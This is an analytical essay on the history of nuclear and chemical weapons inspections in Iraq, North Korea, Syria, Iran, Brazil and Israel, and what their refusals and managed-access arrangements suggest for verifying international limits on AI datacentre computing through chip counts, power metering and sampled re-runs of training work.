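Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the Gulf War early the next year. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. Iraq accepted the terms in writing, but the Council could have bound it without its consent. An embargo on Iraqi oil was to last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, which gave the government a strong financial reason to cooperate.

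Iraq obstructed the inspectors almost from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots near a team photographing lorries leaving a military site at Fallujah. The lorries were carrying undeclared calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. In September another team found papers on nuclear weapon design in a Baghdad building, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in the car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

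The standoff at the Ministry of Agriculture in July 1992 lasted longer. UNSCOM believed the building held records of Iraq's missile programme. Iraq objected that searching a civilian ministry would violate its sovereignty. The inspectors watched the exits for 17 days, until a man tried to stab one of them and they withdrew. Iraq then admitted a team without nationals of the countries that had fought it in the Gulf War. The team found nothing important and could not tell whether the records had ever been there.

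Despite all this, by 1998 UNSCOM had destroyed, or supervised the destruction of, 48 long-range missiles, about 38,500 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents. The IAEA had removed the last of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material by February 1994. UNSCOM uncovered the biological weapons programme partly through suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and handed over many more documents after a senior official defected in August. Chip export records could expose undeclared computing capacity in a similar way.

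Iraq also objected to inspectors of certain nationalities and to the inspection of certain places. In November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors, and UNSCOM withdrew nearly all its other staff. Russia negotiated the return of the whole team, including the Americans, a week later. Iraq then refused to open eight "presidential sites", large compounds of palaces and offices, citing sovereignty and national dignity.

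With American forces gathering in the Gulf, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated terms in Baghdad in February 1998. Iraq confirmed that inspectors could go anywhere, but at the eight presidential sites senior diplomats would accompany them in a special group led by an Annan appointee. The group visited all eight sites in March and April and found no banned weapons. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, reported that Iraq had cleared the sites extensively beforehand, which Iraq said it had done to prepare for air strikes. The agreement upheld the inspectors' right of access, but the months of argument had given Iraq time to remove anything it wanted to hide.

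Iraq withdrew its cooperation with UN inspectors in stages from August 1998. On 16 December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. No UN inspector returned to search for banned weapons for almost four years.

Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and early in 1999 American newspapers reported evidence that some of the complaints were justified. According to the *Washington Post*, American intelligence had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video monitoring system to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Many UNSCOM inspectors were on loan from governments, which went on paying them. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI inspectorate would have few specialists to choose from, so it would be tempted to borrow staff from governments as UNSCOM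 did.

In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" in Resolution 1441 and cancelled the special terms for presidential sites. Iraq gave inspectors better access than ever before as an American invasion force assembled nearby. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The IAEA found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway, and the American team that searched afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Other governments could reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors would not protect them from attack.

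### North Korea: an inspection postponed for good

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. The IAEA checked this claim by chemical analysis. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when the separation happened. The samples indicated several separations over three years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared.

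The IAEA suspected that North Korea was storing waste from the separation work at two sites near the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and thought that inspecting them could settle the question. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also objected to the agency's use of American satellite photographs. On 9 February 1993 IAEA Director General Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first the agency had sought over a state's objections. The Board supported Blix and gave North Korea a month to comply.

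On 12 March North Korea instead announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's alleged bias as such events. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider and to admit inspectors but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

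North Korea still did not open the two sites, and in May 1994 it destroyed another source of evidence by unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting the IAEA select some for measurement. The agency had hoped to learn how long the rods had been in the reactor, and so whether North Korea had removed an earlier load of fuel and extracted plutonium from it. Blix told the Council in June that this opportunity was gone. The United States prepared sanctions and considered air strikes, but former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and reopened negotiations.

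Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its separation plant, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor them. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea did not have to let the IAEA check its original declaration until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components.

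The project never reached that stage. The freeze collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea was valuable because it let inspectors confirm for eight years that a known source of plutonium was idle. But it did so by postponing the inspection that had started the dispute. A host state for AI datacentres could offer a similar deal, letting inspectors watch idle chips while refusing to explain what those chips had done before. If its treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, the state might also use that time to complete a 90-day training run.

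### Syria: access after a change of government

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that it said was a secret nuclear reactor close to completion. Satellite images showed that Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). The agency received no information about the alleged reactor until April 2008, so Syria had destroyed most of the visible evidence before anybody asked for an inspection.

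*Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that President Bashar al-Assad's government refused the IAEA's first request to inspect the site. The refusal cannot have lasted long, because the Board's later resolution (IAEA, 2011) mentions a visit in June 2008. After that visit, Syria refused to discuss the site in substance or to open other locations the agency thought were connected with it. Syria maintained that the building had been a non-nuclear military facility, but provided no documents to support this.

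In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for not declaring the reactor. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, with six against and 11 abstaining, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*. *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, reports that China and Russia voted against it. Both could also have vetoed any action in the Security Council, which heard a briefing on Syria that July and adopted nothing.

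Syria gave inspectors slightly more access in 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew Assad, by letting them take samples at three related locations. At one of them they found a significant number of processed uranium particles, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025. In July 2026 his government wrote to the agency that it had discovered undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors visited two sites in August, one in Deir Ezzor and the other at an undisclosed location that the Syrians had identified to them, as Zappei (2026) reported in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*.

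The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026). The uranium's origin is still unresolved. The inspectors also confirmed that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor. In September the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement to the Board, presented the outcome as proof that the inspection system can settle even the oldest disputes when states cooperate. That is true, but Syria began to cooperate fully only after the government that had built the reactor fell.

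### Iran: how access shrank before the 2025 strikes

Iran's disputes with the IAEA began in 2002, when an opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States, China, Russia and European governments, Iran limited its nuclear programme and applied the IAEA's broader Additional Protocol. In return, the other governments lifted most of the sanctions.

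The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran first exceeded the limits on enrichment and then reduced the inspectors' access. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, as required by a law its parliament passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. Iran had never formally brought the protocol into force, so it could call this the end of a voluntary measure. The agency has since made no complementary access visits in Iran and has not seen the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran also stopped giving the agency early notice of new nuclear facilities, which was due as soon as it decided to build them. The agency regards this notice as a legal duty that Iran cannot drop by itself.

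In September 2023 Iran used its right to reject individual inspectors, withdrawing its acceptance of several with long experience of enrichment plants after the United States, Britain, France and Germany had criticised it at the IAEA's Board of Governors. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed the rejections, but called them unprecedented and disproportionate. Inspections continued with other staff.

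On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at several undeclared locations. Iran also told the agency that month about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June but cancelled when Israel attacked Iran that day.

### Iran after the strikes

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and then withdrew its staff for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited the danger to its sites and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's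 director general, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Later in 2025 Iran allowed some visits again. In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2025), said in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* that inspectors had visited every undamaged facility the agency had asked to see. They did not get into the bombed ones. The IAEA reported in November that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the agreement the same day.

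In February 2026 the IAEA again asked Iran for access, telling it that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It also offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran if inspectors could not visit the site. Iran did not agree to either request. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, two days after a round of indirect American–Iranian talks that Grossi had attended. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran for three months.

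The only site Iran reopened to inspectors was the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian fuel and had suffered little damage. Inspectors went there in early June and again from 12 to 15 September. The agency counts 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, including three units at Bushehr, as undamaged by the 2025 attacks. But in the first half of 2026 Iran gave inspectors no access to any declared facility except Bushehr. In November Grossi told the Board that this had not changed in the latest quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

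The Board responded on 10 June by declaring Iranian cooperation "essential and urgent", with 21 votes in favour (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). On 9 September, it reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The four Western governments that proposed the referral said the Board had delayed this mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

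Iran's position had not changed by the end of the year. In November it told the IAEA that it could not even discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. In early December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that the Supreme Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

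### 440.9 kilograms of uranium

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use fuel enriched to below 5 per cent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. Grossi has said that the 440.9 kg could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, though this does not mean that Iran has a bomb.

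Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's stockpile themselves and estimated the rest from plant records, but they have not seen any of it since. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The stockpile may still be in the Isfahan tunnels, under rubble elsewhere, or somewhere Iran has never declared. Grossi said in November that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

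The agency calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge. Its inspectors normally start from a measured quantity, add what arrives, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with what they find on the next visit. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material between visits. If the inspectors miss the arrivals and departures, they have to find and measure everything again. Even then, a shortfall would be hard to interpret, because bombing might have destroyed some of the uranium and Iran might have hidden some.

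The IAEA knows even less about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether the plant contains any nuclear material, so it has no earlier measurement to compare with later ones. In November the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

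### Can a state admit inspectors under threat of attack?

The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that Iran is legally required to give inspectors access and that nothing practical prevents it. They accept that safety concerns have affected the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but cite repeated assurances from its director general, Rafael Grossi, that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out of the damaged facilities. The IAEA says it could return at short notice.

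Iran replies that this ignores the attacks. Najafi told the Board in November 2025 that no state had ever had to apply safeguards after the bombing of inspected plants containing nuclear material. The damaged buildings were probably contaminated inside, and with new strikes possible, Iran could not safely send even its own technicians there. Najafi concluded that inspections were "legally impossible and materially impracticable". A year later the ambassador said that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also worries about leaks, and complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

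Iran's fear of attack is clearly justified. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again three months after Najafi's speech, and the United States is also one of the four governments demanding access. If Iran told the IAEA where its uranium was and the information leaked, the next strike could hit the tunnel where the uranium is stored.

However, international law excuses a state on grounds of impossibility only if an event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible, and greater danger or difficulty is not enough. Iran can't meet that test for much of what it has withheld. It could admit inspectors to the Tehran research reactor, which the 2025 strikes did not damage, and apparently did so later that year. The vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels also suggest that people could reach at least the entrance.

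Iranian officials have sometimes described the obstacle as political. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi said a preliminary understanding with Washington required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported. Iran can now trade inspections for concessions, which gives it a reason to keep the sites closed until it gets good terms, although it can answer that a final deal would also remove the threat of attack.

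The Iranian foreign ministry's claim that any non-compliance stems from the attacks is weaker. The Board found Iran non-compliant the day before the first bombs fell, based on six years of disputes over undeclared sites. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) also gives that older investigation as the reason for the referral.

A state hosting datacentres could make Iran's safety argument more convincingly, because it might be under attack without having broken any earlier obligation. Drones damaged Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026. A treaty could limit such arguments by listing what a state must still provide during a war, such as inventories, remote readings and access to undamaged sites.

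### What referral, sanctions, bargaining and force achieved

The length of a refusal has varied from days to decades:

| State | What inspectors could not see | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–92 | Individual buildings and documents | Four days to about three weeks | Pressure from the Security Council, threats of force, and a compromise over who could inspect |
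| Iraq, 1998–2002 | All sites, for UN weapons inspectors | Almost four years | The threat of invasion |
| North Korea | Two suspected waste sites | Since February 1993 | Nothing so far |
| Syria | Places connected with the reactor | About 16 years, from 2008 to 2024 | Limited access under Assad, then a new government |
| Iran | Bombed sites and the uranium from them | Almost 18 months by early December 2026 | Nothing so far |

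Referral alone has never opened a closed site. What happened afterwards depended mainly on whether the permanent members agreed, and their votes on the IAEA's Board were a good guide to this:

| Referral | Votes for, against and abstaining | Permanent members against | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 28, 2, 4 | China | Asked it to cooperate, without sanctions |
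| Iran, 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | None | Ordered it to stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | China and Russia | Nothing |
| Iran, 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | China and Russia | Held a meeting in October |

This would be a serious problem for an AI treaty that relied on the Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto, and either might use it to protect a host whose datacentres served its own companies.

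Sanctions seem to have helped when they were heavy and the target could have them lifted by cooperating. They were probably one reason Iran accepted the 2015 agreement, which gave the IAEA its widest access there. But the agreement came nine years after the referral, and the access lasted only five years. In Iraq the embargo did immense harm to civilians, and the government still ended inspections in 1998, when it no longer expected cooperation to bring relief.

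The 2015 agreement also contained a way around the veto. Any of the main participants could complain that Iran was in serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to stop the sanctions returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and six earlier resolutions came back into effect that September, though Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. The procedure has not brought inspectors back, and may have made Iran less willing to cooperate in the short term.

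Negotiated access has come faster, but inspectors have usually had to give up something they wanted. The Agreed Framework with North Korea came about 20 months after the request for a special inspection, and it postponed that inspection indefinitely. The 1998 terms for inspecting Iraq's palaces took a few months to agree, and the inspectors found the buildings cleared. Iran's Cairo agreement with the inspectors lasted ten weeks.

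Governments got more cooperation with inspections by threatening force than by using it. Iraq cooperated most fully in the winter of 2002 to 2003, with an invasion force nearby. Air strikes in January 1993 did get Iraq to let UN aircraft fly again. But after the bombing in 1998, Iraq had no inspectors for four years, and the 2025 strikes on Iran left the IAEA knowing less about Iran's uranium than before. Israel's 2007 attack destroyed Syria's reactor but did nothing to open the site to inspectors. Force can destroy a facility that inspectors cannot enter, but it also gives the state a reason, sometimes a genuine one, to keep them out.

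Four cases are too few to support firm rules, and all of them are failures of inspection. Many other states have settled questions with the IAEA without a crisis. The four governments were also unusually isolated, and Iraq had already been defeated in war. A prosperous host of AI datacentres would have more friends, but it would have more to lose from a long dispute because it would depend on foreign chips, customers and investment.

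### What a similar gap would mean for chips

By 5 December 2026 the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 540 days. If inspectors could not inspect the campus in H for as long, its operator would have time for six 90-day training runs. With half a million H100-class chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the campus could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations in that time, 30 times as many as the 100,000-chip run described earlier. The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months just to go from its finding against Iran to a referral.

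The operator could also move chips out. Removing 100,000 in 540 days would mean taking out about 185 a day, or 23 servers with eight chips each, which one lorry could easily carry. Satellites might photograph the lorry, as they photographed the vehicles at Isfahan, but the pictures would not show what was inside.

When the inspectors returned, they could identify missing chips by checking serial numbers against their last inventory, but they could not tell whether a chip had left for a year and come back. They would also have trouble establishing what the remaining chips had been used for. Uranium traces are difficult to remove, and inspectors in Syria still found particles about 17 years after the government levelled the reactor site. A prohibited training run leaves no comparable residue on the chips, and the operator can delete the logs.

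The missing chips would be easier to find than Iran's uranium in one respect. The uranium can sit in a sealed container underground without power, but chips are useful only while they run. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 100,000 chips need about 200 MW, all of which ends up as heat. An operator who reassembled them at one secret site would have to hide a power supply large enough for a small city. Dividing them among dozens of ordinary commercial datacentres would be much safer, but would make them harder to use for a single large training run.

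## Managed access: letting inspectors in while keeping secrets

A host state can have secrets worth protecting even if it has broken no rule. Managed access lets inspectors into a site under agreed limits that protect those secrets. The state may cover a machine, restrict the inspectors' route or limit the output of their instruments, but it must then help them answer their question another way.

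This duty distinguishes managed access from a refusal, which leaves inspectors with nothing, and from a staged tour, where the state may show visitors a great deal but chooses the rooms and does not have to explain why a door is locked. Visitors cannot always tell a staged tour from managed access. American scientists toured an Israeli reactor for years without discovering what it was for. In 2004, by contrast, the IAEA settled a dispute with Brazil by letting it keep equipment hidden under strict conditions.

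### What the chemical and nuclear rules allow

The most detailed list of methods is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The negotiators wrote it with chemical sites in mind, but a datacentre could use something similar:

| Method in the Convention | Possible use in a datacentre |
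|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and cover sensitive equipment | Cover cabling and cooling designs, but leave chip serial numbers visible |
| Log off computers and turn off displays | Turn off screens that show customers' work |
| Limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present | Use an instrument that reports only whether a record is true |
| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random | Let them choose halls or racks at random |
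| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts | Send one inspector into a military customer's hall |

Copying the list unchanged would be a mistake. It gives "computer or electronic systems" as examples of equipment that a state may cover. Computers are usually incidental at a chemical plant, but inspectors come to a datacentre to examine them. H could use the same words to argue for covering nearly everything on the campus.

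If inspectors choose at random which part of a site to enter, most of the site stays protected and the state cannot predict which part they will see. Suppose the campus in H has 20 halls, two of which contain undeclared chips. Inspectors who choose five halls at random have a 45 per cent chance of entering at least one of those two. If they choose ten, the chance is 76 per cent. This works only if H learns the choice too late to move the chips.

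The state might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway, to show that a hidden object has nothing to do with the suspicion. Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable. They may not look for clearly irrelevant information or keep irrelevant material they have collected.

No challenge inspection has yet tested these rules, but the Convention's text, as published by the OPCW, also applies them to routine inspections of plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. Those inspections last no more than 24 hours and mainly check that the plant is not making any of the most dangerous listed chemicals. Managed access is easier to agree on when inspectors have such a narrow question to answer.

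The IAEA's Additional Protocol has a shorter rule that names no methods. Article 7, in the text from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons. The state may tell the agency in advance where it expects to need such limits. Whatever the two sides arrange, the agency must still be able to do what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

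Article 7 does not list national security in general as a reason for managed access. The United States added that reason to its own protocol, and the official analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* notes that states without nuclear weapons do not have the same right. Many hosts of AI datacentres will have military customers, so hosts would presumably ask for the Chemical Weapons Convention's version, which protects every member's national security.

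### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende uses centrifuges that the Brazilian navy designed. Pipes carrying uranium gas link the centrifuges into groups called cascades. An operator could rearrange the pipes, or pass the gas through repeatedly, to make material for weapons instead of power-station fuel. The IAEA therefore wanted to see inside the cascade hall.

Brazil wanted to keep its centrifuges hidden behind panels. It said that they had two magnetic bearings where other designs had one, and that competitors would profit from seeing them. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, by Squassoni and Fite, says that Brazil reportedly feared two hours would not be enough time to shield the secret parts before inspectors came in. There were also persistent rumours that the panels hid a design Brazil had obtained covertly from Germany or Pakistan. Some observers estimated that the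 plant could make enough uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil vigorously denied.

In April 2004 Brazil prevented inspectors from seeing many of the centrifuge components. It later proposed keeping the two-metre-high panels around the machines but lowering them slightly, so that inspectors could see the tubes leading in and out. When inspectors returned on 19 October, they saw the pipes and valves, but panels still hid the other parts, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. They came again on 16 November. Nine days later the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle and said he was confident it would allow credible inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

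In Squassoni and Fite's cautious account of the terms, Brazil could apparently hide the bearings in the first part of the plant, which had four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later parts. The IAEA would add seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas entered and left the cascades.

Inspectors can find out whether uranium is missing, and whether the plant has done what its operator declared, by measuring how much uranium goes in, how much comes out and how enriched it is. They do not need to see the bearings to do this. The main danger is a hidden connection through which the operator feeds in undeclared uranium or removes the product, so it was important that inspectors could see the pipes. The agreement could not settle the rumours about where the design came from, but the IAEA could check the uranium without knowing this.

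The arrangement seems to have lasted. An IAEA spokesperson later said that the agency had the access it needed, according to the Mail & Guardian. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) mentions unannounced joint inspections with the IAEA and 80 surveillance cameras across the two countries, but does not give the number at Resende. Brazil still had to negotiate for about seven months for this settlement, even though it had a good reputation and had not yet put gas in the centrifuges.

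### The American visits to Dimona

Israel built its nuclear complex at Dimona with French help and told the United States that the reactor was for research. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, count eight visits by American scientists between 1961 and 1969, seven of them after President Kennedy forced Israel to accept regular visits. The visitors never found the six-storey underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Israel had finished the plant by 1965 and was producing plutonium for weapons in 1966.

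The January 1965 visit looked much like an inspection. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission sent the report on the visit to Congress (Brown 1965). The three visitors had asked to start on Friday afternoon, but their hosts said too many people would still be working there, so they got about ten and a half hours on Saturday instead. Israeli staff took away their cameras and gave them a timetable that left out two fuel plants and allowed an hour and a half for lunch. The visitors got both plants added and lunch shortened to half an hour.

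Using records and a partial count, the team accounted for about 25 tonnes of uranium. But its hosts ruled that questions about uranium bought abroad were outside the scope of the visit, and nobody on any of the visits so far had examined the workshop area. The team admitted that it had not seen every facility, yet judged the visit a "satisfactory basis" for concluding that Dimona had no near-term possibility of developing weapons.

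In April 1967 another team asked to wipe surfaces for traces of radioactive material. Israel refused because the original agreement did not allow instruments, photographs or sampling. The team's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) nevertheless concluded that "There is no irradiated fuel reprocessing plant in existence or under construction". Weeks later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first nuclear devices.

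One of the visitors, Edwin Kintner, remembered much more freedom. In *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner* (Cohen and Miller, 1994), he said that the laboratory's director drove the team wherever it asked to go and sent for the keys to locked warehouses. He also recalled climbing down into a waste tank with a Geiger counter. This conflicts with the ban on instruments in 1967, but Kintner was unsure which years the visits took place, and the rules may have changed. When Miller explained that the separation plant had been operating under the team's feet, Kintner found it hard to believe.

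Miller's account of the deception explains how visitors with such freedom could still miss the plant. Israel had reportedly built a false control room that displayed too low a power level. Miller also quoted a book's claim that workers bricked over the lifts to the underground floors before each visit, which would have hidden them even from visitors with the right to open any door.

The inspectors at Resende knew what was behind the panels and could measure what went in and came out, but those at Dimona did not know that the separation plant existed, and nobody watched the fuel between visits. Cohen and Burr write that Israel processed the reactor's fuel every six months, while the Americans came about once a year. A camera and seals at the reactor might therefore have revealed more than another day of walking around. Wipe samples would also have helped, but they might not have been conclusive,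 because Israel openly held 150 grams of French plutonium at Dimona for research and could have blamed that for any traces.

### What a datacentre has to hide and what it can show

The developer's code needs protecting as well as the model's weights and customers' data, because it would show a competitor how to train a similar model. Inspectors have no need to read any of these themselves, and they can measure a good deal without doing so:

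| Evidence | What inspectors could learn | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers | Which chips are present, and whether they match sales and licence records | The size and type of the operator's stock |
| Power draw | The most chips that could have been running, and when | How busy the site is |
| Network links | Whether groups of chips could have trained one large model together | The design of the cluster |
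| Building plans | Whether there are halls or cable routes that nobody declared | Which buildings an attacker should hit |

Inspectors could read the building plans on site and leave without a copy. They could also compare the plans with the campus's power supply to look for a hidden hall. If a one-gigawatt campus held 100,000 undeclared chips, the meter at the main grid connection would show about 200 MW more than the total for the declared halls. An operator could run the hidden hall on its own generators, but these would need fuel, and the hall would still have to get rid of its heat.

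The false control room at Dimona is a good reason for inspectors to use their own meters instead of the operator's displays. If H had promised a foreign government not to enter a hall, inspectors would have to install the meters outside it. If H controlled the hall's power and network cables, meters on those cables could give some information about what happened inside without breaking that promise.

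### Counting chips and watching the exits

The simplest proposal, from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit each declared datacentre, count its chips and install security cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret datacentres, because few companies can make advanced chips and a hidden site may be hard to find.

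If each server holds eight chips, the campus in H would have about 62,500 servers. Inspectors could open a random sample of 300 rather than all of them. If one server in a hundred did not contain the chips on the operator's list, the sample would include at least one such server about 95 per cent of the time. The cameras could face the doors and loading bays, to record servers coming and going but no customer's work.

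H could still interfere by cutting the cameras' power or refusing entry to a technician. The inspectors would then have to repeat the count, as the IAEA must now do with Iran's uranium. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips had been doing.

### Re-running samples of the work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the remaining problem in two. Inspectors need to check that the operator's account of its declared work is true, and that the site had no spare capacity for undeclared work. One proposal could help with both:

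1. The operator keeps a log of every large job and saves copies of each model at intervals during training. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file but does not disclose what is in it.
2. The inspectors later choose some of the intervals at random.
3. The operator sends the saved models, code and data for those intervals to a small datacentre that both sides have checked and guard together.
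4. Computers there repeat the work from one saved copy to the next and report only whether the results match.
5. The inspectors add up the computing time that the confirmed jobs needed and compare it with what the whole campus could have supplied.

Over 90 days, half a million chips can supply about 1.08 billion chip-hours. A prohibited run using 100,000 of them throughout would take 216 million chip-hours, a fifth of the total. If the operator disguised that run as ordinary work, making a fifth of the logged intervals false, 14 random samples would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. A run on 10,000 chips would use only 2 per cent of the total, which the operator could easily hide among idle time and failed jobs.

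Much of this method is still unproven at scale, and Scher and Thiergart call a jointly trusted datacentre "a tall order". The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspectors must decide how close a match has to be. An operator might also design code and data that pass the test while concealing the job's real purpose, and Baker and colleagues say better tests for such tricks still need research.

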